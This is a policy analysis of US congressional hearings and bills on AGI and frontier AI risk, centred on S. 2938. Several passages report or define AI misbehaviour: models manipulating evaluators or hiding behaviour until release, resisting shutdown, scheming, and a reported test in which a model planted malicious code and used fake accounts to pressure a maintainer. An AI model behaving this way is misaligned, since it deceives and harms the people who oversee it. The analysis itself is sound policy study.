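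Amodei divided the risks of AI by how soon they might arrive. Bias and misinformation were already present, and autonomous systems might threaten humanity in the long term. He concentrated on a medium-term risk, the misuse of biology. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024), records his argument that some steps in making a biological weapon require expert knowledge that people cannot find in textbooks or through Google, and that this helps keep the public safe. He said Anthropic had spent six months studying the problem with biosecurity experts and found that AI tools could already supply some of this knowledge, though incompletely and unreliably. If progress continued at the same rate, he saw a "substantial risk" that AI could supply all of it within two to three years, which would enable many more people to carry out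 a large attack.

The argument assumes that progress would continue in this area, which Amodei called a straightforward extrapolation, and that a lack of knowledge is the main thing that stops attackers. But attackers also need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, which a chatbot's instructions may not replace. Amodei himself described the need for expert knowledge as only one of the things that keep people safe. He gave no figures from Anthropic's study in his spoken testimony.

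Amodei asked for tests that new models would have to pass before release, including tests by outside experts and government national security specialists. He also wanted public money for research on testing, because developers could not yet find all of a model's bad behaviour before releasing it widely. He wanted the government to protect the supply of AI chips and prevent the theft of models, arguing that this would give the United States enough of a lead to impose strict standards on its own companies without falling behind. He was open to either a new agency or more powers for existing ones, as long as it happened quickly. He told senators to aim for 2025 or 2026 on biology, with "some chance of 2024".

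Bengio was more concerned about AI that nobody could control. He had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but after ChatGPT he revised this to "a few years or decades". He called the shortest estimate, about five years, really worrying because protective measures would take longer than that to develop. He said a system might do harm because a malicious person told it to, or because it pursued its goal in a way its makers had not intended.

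He asked governments to consider four factors: who has access to a system, how well its aims match human values, how intelligent it is, and how much it can affect the world. If governments cannot make a system's aims reliable, they can still reduce the danger in other ways, such as limiting who uses it or keeping it off the internet.

Bengio wanted licences, independent audits and as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable. He estimated that good regulation could make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely, but did not explain the calculation to the senators. Since some people would break the rules anyway, he also wanted secure laboratories to develop defences against a rogue AI. Several democracies would run the laboratories together, in case one of the governments stopped being democratic.

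Russell gave no date for AGI, but said many researchers saw it on the horizon. He considered chatbots one piece of AGI, not AGI itself. He estimated AGI's cash value at $14 quadrillion or more, and thought this would keep the industry pursuing it whatever the risks.

In the written version, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) described his research as trying to find out how people could keep power "forever" over more powerful entities. He told the senators that the central difficulty is that people give machines goals that leave out something important. Social media algorithms, for example, had the goal of getting clicks and learned to reach it by manipulating users and polarising societies. In his view, large language models make the problem worse because nobody knows what their goals are. They learn to imitate people and probably pick up human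 goals in the process.

Russell's social media example supports his claim that a badly chosen goal can cause widespread harm. It is weaker evidence for a permanent loss of control, because a social media company can switch its algorithm off. That argument also depends on a sufficiently capable system foreseeing that it would be switched off and preventing it. Russell cited the computer scientist Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control once they surpassed human abilities.

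Russell's remedies included a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people and a "kill switch" for any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself. He also wanted the government to remove systems from the market if they broke certain rules, for instance by helping terrorists make biological weapons. According to figures he had seen, investors were putting about $10 billion a month into AGI start-ups, a rate roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. No agency could match that spending, but a company that couldn't sell its product until it fixed the fault would have a strong reason to spend its own money on safety.

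All three witnesses were wary of releasing the most powerful models for anyone to download. Amodei explained that a company can monitor how customers use a model on its own servers, change the model, or cut off users who abuse it, but can do none of these things after releasing it for download.

Blumenthal was the only senator who pursued the subject of superhuman AI. He imagined a system that decided on its own to create a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water supply, and asked about emergency shutdowns and mandatory accident reports. He also overstated the witnesses' views, saying that all three thought superhuman AI was perhaps "just a couple of years away". Bengio reminded him that it could also take a couple of decades.

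Hawley listed his own priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security. He asked Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic and how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan might affect chip supplies, then turned to the low pay of Kenyan workers who had screened violent material for OpenAI. Klobuchar asked about fake election videos and telephone scams, and Blackburn about privacy and musicians. Even Blumenthal's first question was about the 2024 election, and his office's *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders About Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* began its account of the questioning with election security. Still, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website whose users often discuss existential risk, was surprised by how much of the hearing dealt with that risk and posted the relevant passages as *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing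 AI*.

### What former insiders said about AGI

On September 17, 2024, the subcommittee heard from four people who had left large AI companies or their boards. Helen Toner had served on OpenAI's board until the dispute over Altman's leadership in November 2023. William Saunders had worked at OpenAI for three years on ways to understand and control AI, and had resigned in February 2024. Margaret Mitchell had been a researcher at Google, and David Evan Harris had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta.

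Toner said the biggest gap between how insiders and the public see AI companies concerned AGI, according to *Transcript*, a record of the hearing on the website Tech Policy Press (Hendrix, 2024). She said outsiders tended to treat talk of human-level AI as science fiction or marketing, while inside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic building it was "an entirely serious goal". In her account, many employees thought they might reach it in 10 or 20 years, and some believed it could be one to three years away. Many of the same people thought that success could at worst lead to human extinction.

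Toner did not give her own date for AGI. She testified about what people in the companies believed, which she was well placed to know, but their belief is not independent evidence that AGI was close. It does show that the companies were trying to build something that some of their own staff thought could be fatal, and that could give Congress reason to act whether or not the staff were right.

In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) quoted OpenAI's definition of AGI and told the senators that it meant systems able to do most human jobs. He said such a system was plausible "in as little as three years". As part of his evidence, he described training for years as a teenager for an international computing competition in which OpenAI's newest system, o1, had just reached the gold-medal standard. An earlier system had failed to qualify. A competition sets short, well-defined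 problems, so the result was stronger evidence of progress in programming than of an ability to do most jobs.

Saunders doubted that OpenAI would be ready. He explained that developers train models by rewarding them when they appear to do the right thing, so a sufficiently clever system could learn to manipulate the people who judge it, or hide bad behaviour until after its release. OpenAI had set up a team to solve this problem, but its leaders had resigned after struggling to get resources, and the team no longer existed. He also described long periods when he or hundreds of other employees could have got around the company's security and stolen its best models, including GPT-4.

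Toner gave an example of safety rules failing under commercial pressure. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint board to approve new releases, but Microsoft gave GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, Toner said the answer depended on how fast the company's research advanced, and that she had serious concerns if its boldest predictions were right.

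Mitchell's opening statement did not mention AGI. She had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known paper on the risks of large language models. She said the industry collected ever more data without properly addressing people's consent, credit or payment, and then released systems that might work badly for some groups. She thought developers could foresee much of this harm but had too little incentive to look for it. She wanted them to study a system's likely effects before building it, and to publish how well it worked for different groups.

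Harris also focused on existing problems, especially fake videos in elections and companies that had cut their safety teams. He argued that voluntary promises do not work, because companies that keep them lose customers to less careful competitors. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an attendee's account, noted that the witnesses insisted it was not too late to act.

Mitchell and Saunders both wanted protection for whistleblowers and more disclosure by companies, and Toner argued that such measures would help whether or not AGI came soon. The difference between Mitchell and Saunders matters more when a policy addresses only one kind of risk. A licence for only the most powerful models would do nothing about a biased hiring tool, and a report on how well a model serves different groups would not reveal whether it could hide its behaviour from its makers.

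Blumenthal raised AGI in his opening statement. He again chose the shortest forecast, one to three years, and called it "the latest prediction". Hawley compared what Altman had promised in 2023 with what Toner had seen, and asked her about the claim that regulation would help China. She called that claim an "all-purpose excuse". Durbin asked whether the government had enough expertise to regulate AI. Kennedy asked what a licence would achieve and whether companies should tell customers that they were talking to a machine. Klobuchar asked about payment for journalists and fake election videos. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, asked about an agreement that gave government researchers access to new models.

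### What the witnesses stood to gain

Hawley said at the 2024 hearing that executives who testified always seemed to have "a very significant financial interest in what they're saying". He was complaining about optimistic promises, but executives can also profit from warnings. If a chief executive tells the Senate that his product may soon be powerful enough to endanger humanity, investors may conclude that it is very valuable. Licensing could also protect companies that are already ahead. Marcus warned in 2023 that heavy rules might "keep out the little players" because only large companies could afford to comply.

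Altman answered some of these objections. He told Kennedy that he owned no shares in OpenAI, and he wanted the strictest rules to apply to his own company and its main rivals, with lighter ones for start-ups and researchers. Marcus, who had criticised OpenAI throughout the hearing, said he believed Altman's fears were sincere. But Altman later dropped his support for licensing, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that he opposed requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model.

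A better reply is that people with much less to gain gave similar warnings. Bengio and Russell were academics, and Bengio had helped invent the methods that now worried him. Saunders had given up a job at one of the most successful companies in the industry. If fear of AGI were only a sales pitch, former employees would have little reason to repeat it while accusing their former employer of neglecting safety.

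These witnesses had some stake in the issue. Bengio asked for a large increase in spending on AI safety research, which could benefit researchers like him. The official hearing page, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024), listed Mitchell by her old job at Google, although she worked for Hugging Face, an AI company with its own commercial interests. Amodei and Saunders had also both worked at OpenAI, and Toner had sat on its board, so the three may have picked up the same assumptions there. The witnesses' agreement is good evidence that their fear was sincere, but weaker evidence that it was correct.

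### How the forecasts fared

Amodei's biological forecast is the only one whose time frame had mostly passed by late 2026, and it was partly right. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treated the model as having reached the company's lower threshold for biological and chemical risk, which covers known kinds of weapon. In November, Anthropic judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold, which covers new kinds.

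*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 beginners attempted tasks in a real laboratory. Help from AI models of mid-2025, two years after Amodei testified, did not significantly change whether they completed a core set of tasks. This fits the objection that practical skill is a separate barrier for attackers. The experiment did not cover the stronger models of 2026 or people who already had training.

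Marcus's 50-year estimate for AGI was a rough guess, but his description of AI's weaknesses soon became outdated. He expected people to look back in 20 years and laugh at how poorly the systems of 2023 reasoned, but it took about three years. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of a major conjecture in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. His complaint about reliability has held up better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested models on questions that people find easy. The five best models answered at least 96% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently.

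The three years in Saunders's forecast end in September 2027. By OpenAI's definition, AGI had not clearly arrived by late 2026. The Remote Labor Index, a rough measure, tests AI systems on real freelance projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 matched or beat human professionals on 41.3% of them. That is less than half, and freelance projects are only a small part of the economy. But the best system's score in October 2025 was 2.5%, so his forecast is harder to dismiss than when he made it.

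The loss of control that Bengio and Russell feared had not happened, although smaller signs of the behaviour behind it had appeared. In a July 2026 test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had turned off the model's cyber safeguards for the test and reported that no harm resulted. The five years that Bengio considered most worrying run until July 2028.

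## AGI as a danger: bills to test frontier models before release

Witnesses who feared AGI had asked the Senate for licences, safety tests and an agency to run them. Between September 2023 and September 2025, senators produced two bipartisan frameworks, which are outlines with no legal force, and two bipartisan bills. None of the four uses the term AGI, and only the last, S. 2938, deals with superintelligence.

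### The Hawley-Blumenthal framework

Hawley and Blumenthal announced their framework on September 8, 2023, about six weeks after they questioned Amodei, Bengio and Russell. Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI protections, according to *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy. He hoped to have a detailed bill ready by the end of that year.

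The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), as reproduced in AGORA, would have an independent oversight body license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a license, a developer would have to manage risks, test its models before release, control the quality and use of its data, and report harmful incidents. The body could audit companies that applied.

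The framework went further than Altman's proposal in May because it covered GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling. It also dealt with Hawley's objections to an agency by setting strict conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff and letting people sue AI companies over harm from their models.

Most of the harms listed in the framework were already happening, including breaches of privacy, fake sexual images of real people and interference in elections. The framework also covered children's use of AI and exports of advanced AI to China and Russia. The oversight body would also monitor effects on employment, Blumenthal's main worry in May. The framework did not mention loss of control, although Bengio and Russell had both just testified about it. The licensing requirement could still have covered the systems they feared, because the framework did not limit which risks a developer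 had to test for.

The framework gave no measure of "sophisticated", so a company could not have worked out whether its model needed a licence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that Congress would have to define the key elements of a licensing scheme before anyone could run one properly. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill on testing frontier models two years later, and it left licensing for Congress to consider afterwards.

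### Romney's framework and bill

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas) and Angus King (I-Maine) published a framework covering biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks from AI. Their statement, published by Reed's office as *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, described it as the first framework from Congress to deal only with extreme risks from future models.

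AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold taken from an executive order President Biden signed in October 2023. The models must also be either general-purpose or intended for work in bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators described such models as "still yet to be developed", so the rules would not have applied to any product then on sale. By 2025 at least one model, xAI's Grok 4, had passed the threshold.

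Oversight would begin with companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing hardware, which would check who their customers were and report big purchases. A developer would notify the government before starting a training run, then build in safeguards against the four risks and protect the model from theft. The model would need a licence before release, with different tiers for different levels of risk. A low-risk model might be licensed for anyone to download, while a riskier one might go only to customers the developer had vetted. The senators left open who would issue the licences, but suggested the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency or a committee of existing agencies.

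The evaluation for a licence would "only consider" safeguards against the four risks. A model that refused to help anyone build a weapon but resisted its operators' attempts to shut it down could therefore have passed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, objected to this gap. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) praised the senators for addressing extreme risks directly, but argued that an AI system could cause a catastrophe even when well-meaning people were using it. MIRI's full comments (2024) called the chance that such systems would pose an existential risk "significant" unless developers took extreme care.

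Romney spoke of risks to "our humanity at large", so he may have had more in mind than the four threats. But misuse is easier to write into a law, because an official can compare what a person could do with and without a model, and can ask weapons experts to judge the difference. In 2024 there was no comparable way to measure how likely a model was to escape control.

On December 19, 2024, the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024). It kept the 10^26 threshold, added radiological weapons to the list of risks, and gave the work to a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department.

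Under the bill (AGORA's copy, 2024), the office would first estimate how well a person could create one of the listed threats without a frontier model. It would then design an evaluation to test whether a model raised the danger above that baseline. The developer would run the evaluation itself and send the office the results with notice of its plan to release the model. The office could then open a review, which it would have to finish within 90 days. If it found that the developer had not done enough to reduce a listed risk, it could prohibit the release. The developer could ask for another review or appeal to the commerce secretary.

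The bill replaced the framework's licence with a power to object, so developers would no longer need permission and the office would not have to review every model. The bill did not itself require developers to wait for a review to finish, but the commerce secretary could set timelines by regulation. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and other violations carried fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill also authorised $50 million for the office.

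Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supported the bill, described it in MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* as a safeguard against both misuse and misalignment, which means AI pursuing goals that its makers did not intend. The bill's text supports only part of this description, because the office could require tests only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The cyber test might keep a model that was good at breaking into computers off the market, including a misaligned one. A model that deceived its makers in some other way would fall outside the evaluation, though the office would have to study new and unforeseen risks every two years.

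The bill had no chance of passing because it was introduced 15 days before the 118th Congress ended, and Romney retired from the Senate. But it gave other senators a finished text they could use, and S. 2938 repeats the bill's definition of "deploy" almost word for word.

### What S. 2938 requires

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), on September 29, 2025, and it went to the Commerce Committee. The opening section calls for a testing programme as AI "advances toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains", which is a fair description of AGI, although the term does not appear.

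The bill covers any "advanced artificial intelligence system", which it defines as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Unlike Romney's bill, it sets no further condition on what the model is for. It would cover Grok 4 but not Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, even if Alibaba sold it in the United States, because training Qwen3-Max took only about 15% of the threshold number of operations.

The energy secretary could propose a new definition as training methods improve, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. That requires much the same process as passing a bill, so the threshold could stay out of date for years.

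The tests would measure the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident". The definition includes weaponisation by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure such as power grids, and a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets. It also includes a "loss-of-control scenario" and "scheming behavior" by the AI itself, both of which Romney's bill left out.

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as any of seven behaviors. Some are alarming, such as subverting a shutdown mechanism or changing the system's own safety rules without permission. Others are routine, such as behaving contrary to instructions or operating "beyond the scope intended" by designers or operators. A customer service chatbot told to discuss only refunds would meet the definition if it gave a customer a recipe. The definition is far broader than that of Bengio and colleagues. Almost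 every frontier model would show some loss of control under it, so the Energy Department would have to grade incidents by severity to make its figures useful. The breadth would do less harm here than in a criminal law, because the bill does not punish a developer whose model misbehaves in a test.

Scheming behaviour means that an AI system deceives the people who design or operate it, for example by hiding its "true capabilities and objectives" or trying to subvert oversight. Saunders had warned the Senate about this in 2024. Lying to an ordinary user would not clearly count, unless that user was also an operator.

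Section 4 requires every covered developer to take part in the programme and provide what the energy secretary asks for, which can include the model's code, training data, and weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they largely determine what it does. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. No one may deploy a covered system without meeting these duties, and violating the duties or the ban carries a fine of at least $1 million a day.

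Demanding the weights makes sense if a model might be scheming. A tester who can only type questions sees only the model's answers. With the weights, a tester can also examine the model's internal activity, or train it further to check for abilities it did not show at first. But a government office that held the weights of every leading American model would be a very valuable target for spies.

The energy secretary would have 90 days from enactment to set up the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Its staff would run classified tests and use red teams, groups of experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They would arrange independent assessments where feasible, give each developer a report on the risks they found, and recommend ways to contain a dangerous model. They would also help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, escape human control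 or threaten humanity's existence.

Romney's framework had given reasons for considering the Energy Department. It runs the national laboratories, knows high-performance computing, and has long handled classified information. But S. 2938 provides no new money, as Coyle (2025), a blogger on industrial security, pointed out in *Review*. The department would have to take staff and computers from other work, or wait for Congress to fund the work separately.

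Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight. If the department took all 90 days to start the programme, it would have 270 days left to test models and write the plan. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements, and outline ways to monitor computing hardware automatically. It would also have to assess whether the tested systems could approach superintelligence or pose existential risks. The secretary would update the plan at least once a year.

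The most contentious clause requires the programme to develop options, including "potential nationalization", for preventing or managing superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise". Nationalisation would mean government ownership of AI companies or their models. The clause does not give the department the power to nationalise anything. The U.S.-China Commission's 2024 proposal had left the question of ownership open.

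The programme would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The duty to take part has no expiry date, but it would have no practical effect without the programme.

### Superintelligence that only has to match people

S. 2938 defines an AI as superintelligent if it has all three of the following traits or if someone could easily modify it to have them. First, it can work autonomously for long periods, in open-ended settings and towards broad goals. Second, it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks". Third, it may be able to change or improve itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control, posing unprecedented risks to humanity.

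The second trait in the bill is a common definition of AGI. A system that matched a competent professional at most tasks would meet it, even if it outperformed no one at any task. CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, by contrast, described superintelligence as AI "far smarter and more capable than humans", which companies plan to build after AGI.

The other two traits may narrow the definition only slightly. Companies already want AI that can work alone for long periods, because such a system can do more of an employee's job. The third trait requires only that the AI could "potentially" have a capacity that "could plausibly" circumvent control. A system able to do most intellectual work could probably do AI research, including research on itself, so officials might reasonably decide that any autonomous AGI qualified.

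This definition doesn't affect any company's duties, because the bill uses computation alone to decide which systems it covers. MeriTalk described the covered systems as ones "such as those that may attain superintelligence", but a model above the threshold would be covered even if no one expected it to match people at anything. The definition does affect the government's work. Because the bar is low, the Energy Department would have to start preparing options such as nationalisation when AGI seemed likely, rather than waiting for AI that surpassed everyone. That is sensible for a bill about planning ahead, but if Congress later reused the definition in a ban on superintelligence, the ban could outlaw systems that many companies and customers would call AGI.

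### Why "approval" is the wrong word

Several press accounts described S. 2938 as a system of government approval. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a developer could not release a model until it met "required safety criteria", and would pay a fine for each day the model operated without "government clearance". *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, referred to "testing and approval". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a trade press article that otherwise kept close to the bill's text, referred to "pre-market approvals".

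The bill contains no safety criteria for release and no clearance procedure. Section 4 bars developers from deploying a model unless they take part in the programme and hand over the requested material. A developer that did both could lawfully release its model the day after the department issued its report, even if the department found that the model had lied to testers and tried to disable its own monitoring. FedScoop accurately reported that developers would have to submit information before deployment.

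S. 2938 requires a test for loss of control, which Romney's earlier bill could not require, but it gives no one the power to act on the result. Romney's bill would have let the Commerce Department prohibit a model whose risks had not been sufficiently reduced. Senators negotiating a separate draft in September 2026 wanted to give the government power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

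The press accounts may still have been right about the practical effect. S. 2938 does not define "participate" or set a deadline for the department to finish a test. If the secretary decided that a developer had not fully participated until testing was complete, or kept asking for more data, the developer could not release its model without legal risk. Romney's bill limited each review to 90 days and allowed appeals, but S. 2938 does neither. A court might eventually rule that the secretary had gone too far, but a company whose rivals release new models every few weeks could lose many customers while it waited.

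### Models that stay inside the company

"Deploy" in S. 2938 means giving someone access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". This includes selling a model through an app or publishing it for anyone to download, but not using it inside the company. A developer could therefore use thousands of copies for its own research without triggering the ban on deployment.

Drawing the line at release is reasonable to people who worry mainly about misuse, since the public can't misuse a model it can't reach. But it leaves out models used inside an AI company before release. These matter to people who worry about loss of control, because they may have access to the company's code and computers, and perhaps to the training of their own successors. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomes the bill overall but describes its lack of required disclosure before training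 or internal use as a shortcoming.

That criticism is right that the bill does not make disclosure automatic, but the bill covers more of companies' internal work than the criticism implies. A covered developer includes anyone who takes "steps to initiate a training run" of an advanced system. Every covered developer must take part and provide material, whether or not it has released anything, and refusing carries the same daily fine as unlawful deployment. The energy secretary could therefore ask for information about a model that was still in training or used only by staff.

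The department would first have to know that the model existed. S. 2938 requires developers to provide material "on request", but it does not require them to announce a training run, as Romney's framework would have. A reluctant company could also dispute whether the bill covers its model. The bill defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so the company might claim that an unfinished model does not yet qualify. It might also claim that a model it never intends to sell is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". The phrase about initiating a training run weakens the first claim, since it would have little purpose if the law applied only to finished models. Congress could settle both points by requiring notice before large training runs and stating that internal use counts.

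### What the fine would cost

A company that released a model and refused to take part for 90 days would owe at least $90 million. The bill sets no maximum and no criteria for charging more. Romney's bill, by contrast, capped the penalty at $1 million a day.

Biometric Update wrote that the fine was high enough to "bite even the sector's largest companies". The companies' growth has made this doubtful. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that the company's revenue that quarter was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. The minimum fine would take about eight minutes' worth of each day's revenue, and the whole $90 million would equal about half a day's. In the same quarter of 2025, when Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill, Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion, or about $15 million a day, and the minimum fine would have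 taken about a fifteenth of each day's revenue.

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, and an extra $92 million in fines that quarter would have increased the loss by 16%. Even so, a company that expected a new model to bring in billions could afford the minimum fine. It would have more reason to fear a higher fine, or how investors and customers would react if it openly broke federal law. Romney's threat of prison would probably have worried executives more than either bill's fines.

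The same sum could ruin a smaller organisation. Anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system for commercial use counts as a developer, so a start-up that released an adapted version of another company's model would face the same minimum fine as OpenAI. A penalty set as a share of revenue would be fairer to small firms and harder for large ones to ignore.

### The arguments over S. 2938

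Hawley and Blumenthal presented the bill mainly as a way to inform Congress and the public. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley listed national security, civil liberties and protections for workers, and Blumenthal accused AI companies of rushing unsafe products to market. Neither senator mentioned superintelligence in his statement, although the bill defines it and requires plans for it. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* described a memo that did mention loss of control. The sponsors may have thought that jobs and civil liberties would win more support than a danger many voters had not heard of.

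Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, supported the bill, arguing that if Silicon Valley is right that AI could surpass human intelligence, Congress needs to take oversight seriously. MacKenzie published his remarks for the group in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. The argument does not depend on predicting whether the companies are right. If they are, the government will have trained staff and several years of data before it needs them. Otherwise, the tests will show modest abilities and Congress can let the programme end.

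MIRI's author made a similar case, arguing that officials who have already examined a series of models can notice a sudden change in the next one, and that a country that tests its own companies has more credibility when it asks others to do the same. The author also wanted the 360-day plan to cover international agreements, which S. 2938 does not require, because a dangerous system built abroad would threaten Americans too.

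Reason magazine objected that the bill's testing would take time and money that companies could otherwise spend on keeping America's lead in AI. It also quoted Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The bill gives the Energy Department no explicit veto, but the lack of a deadline could give it something close to one. If Congress added a time limit and a right of appeal, Ball's objection would be much weaker, and the government would still get its data.

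Coyle accepted that the bill does not let the Energy Department regulate AI, but called it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to turn into active regulation. Coyle based this partly on the lack of a clause forbidding the department to regulate. That is a weak reason, since a federal agency needs authority from Congress to regulate. The prediction itself is more plausible, because the bill orders the department to recommend licensing requirements within a year. Supporters expect much the same outcome but would call it a benefit.

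Coyle also warned that nothing in the bill would stop the department from sharing developers' information, including under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. That law already exempts trade secrets, so a rival could not get a model's weights by requesting them. Theft or careless handling is the stronger worry. Romney's bill required its office to set up procedures for protecting companies' confidential information. S. 2938 does not, although its tests would be classified.

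Testing before release also has limits that better drafting of a bill cannot remove. Biometric Update quoted Daniel Ho of Stanford University as saying that such tests are important but "not enough", because people learn about a technology as they use it. Ho also wanted developers to report serious problems after release. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework would have required such reports. S. 2938 defines an adverse AI incident in detail but does not require anyone to report one.

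Marsha Blackburn became a cosponsor in March 2026. *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) noted that she sat on the Commerce Committee and chaired a subcommittee, which might help the bill get a hearing there. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing Senate leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

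### The AGI Safety Act

At a hearing on June 25, 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, said he was working on an "AGI Safety Act". According to the hearing transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), the bill would require AGI to be "aligned with human values" and to comply with the laws that apply to people.

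*Washington is waking up to AGI*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, treated the announcement as a sign that Congress was paying more attention to AGI. But Krishnamoorthi does not appear to have introduced a bill of that name, so there is no text to compare with S. 2938.

He described AGI as AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities" and can act without human intervention. This is close to the first two traits of superintelligence in S. 2938, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced three months later. The main difference is the bill's third trait, a potential to modify itself and escape control.

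His standard for release was stricter than theirs: he told the committee that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it is safe". A law based on that standard would need a safety threshold and someone to decide whether a model had met it. It would also have to specify whose values count, since people disagree about many of them. If the law required AI to obey human laws, it would have to make the developer, the operator or the user responsible for violations, because a court cannot fine or imprison a model.

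Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who testified at the same hearing, made a proposal that was easier to put into law. He urged Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risks of weaponisation and loss of control, so that members would have data before making decisions. S. 2938 would create such a programme, although its sponsors do not credit Beall with the idea in the bill or in their statements.

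## AGI as an open question: calls to define and study it

Beall wanted Congress to measure the risks of advanced AI before making decisions about it. A bipartisan group of senators had taken a similar position on AGI a year earlier. On this view, Congress should learn what AGI is, how likely it is and what it would do before racing to build it or restricting it.

### The case for finding out first

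A law that relies on an undefined term can have unintended effects, and the term's meaning can shift after Congress uses it. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in official correspondence, websites, reports and job titles, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). The order did not change existing law. But if Congress had already barred agencies from buying "superintelligence" without defining it, officials would now be using the same word for a chatbot that drafts emails, and a court might have to decide what Congress had meant.

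People who take AGI seriously also disagree about what to look for. In September 2025, about 80 people met in the Capitol to discuss it, including Representatives Bill Foster of Illinois and Ted Lieu of California, both Democrats. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes three definitions that speakers offered. One speaker defined AGI as intellectual labour limited only by computing power, like having "millions of programmers" on call. Another defined it as a machine that could deceive governments and armies so persistently that they lost track of events. A third defined it as a system that could greatly speed up AI research. An official using the second definition would watch for foreign deception campaigns, while one using the third would watch what happens inside AI companies.

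Participants wanted the government to define advanced AI by abilities that matter for security, such as automating research or working alone for long periods, instead of by exam scores. This would make a law clearer, but it also weakens the argument for waiting until AGI is defined, because Congress could write a rule about one dangerous ability without that definition. Romney's bill took this approach to AI's ability to help with weapons.

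The argument that the government lacks its own evidence is stronger. Much of what senators heard in 2023 and 2024 about the timing of AGI came from people who worked, or had worked, for AI companies. An agency that cannot test a model has to rely on its developer's word about whether it is dangerous. Panellists at the Capitol said the government was not equipped to respond to more autonomous systems, and that its efforts were scattered and mostly concerned with current AI.

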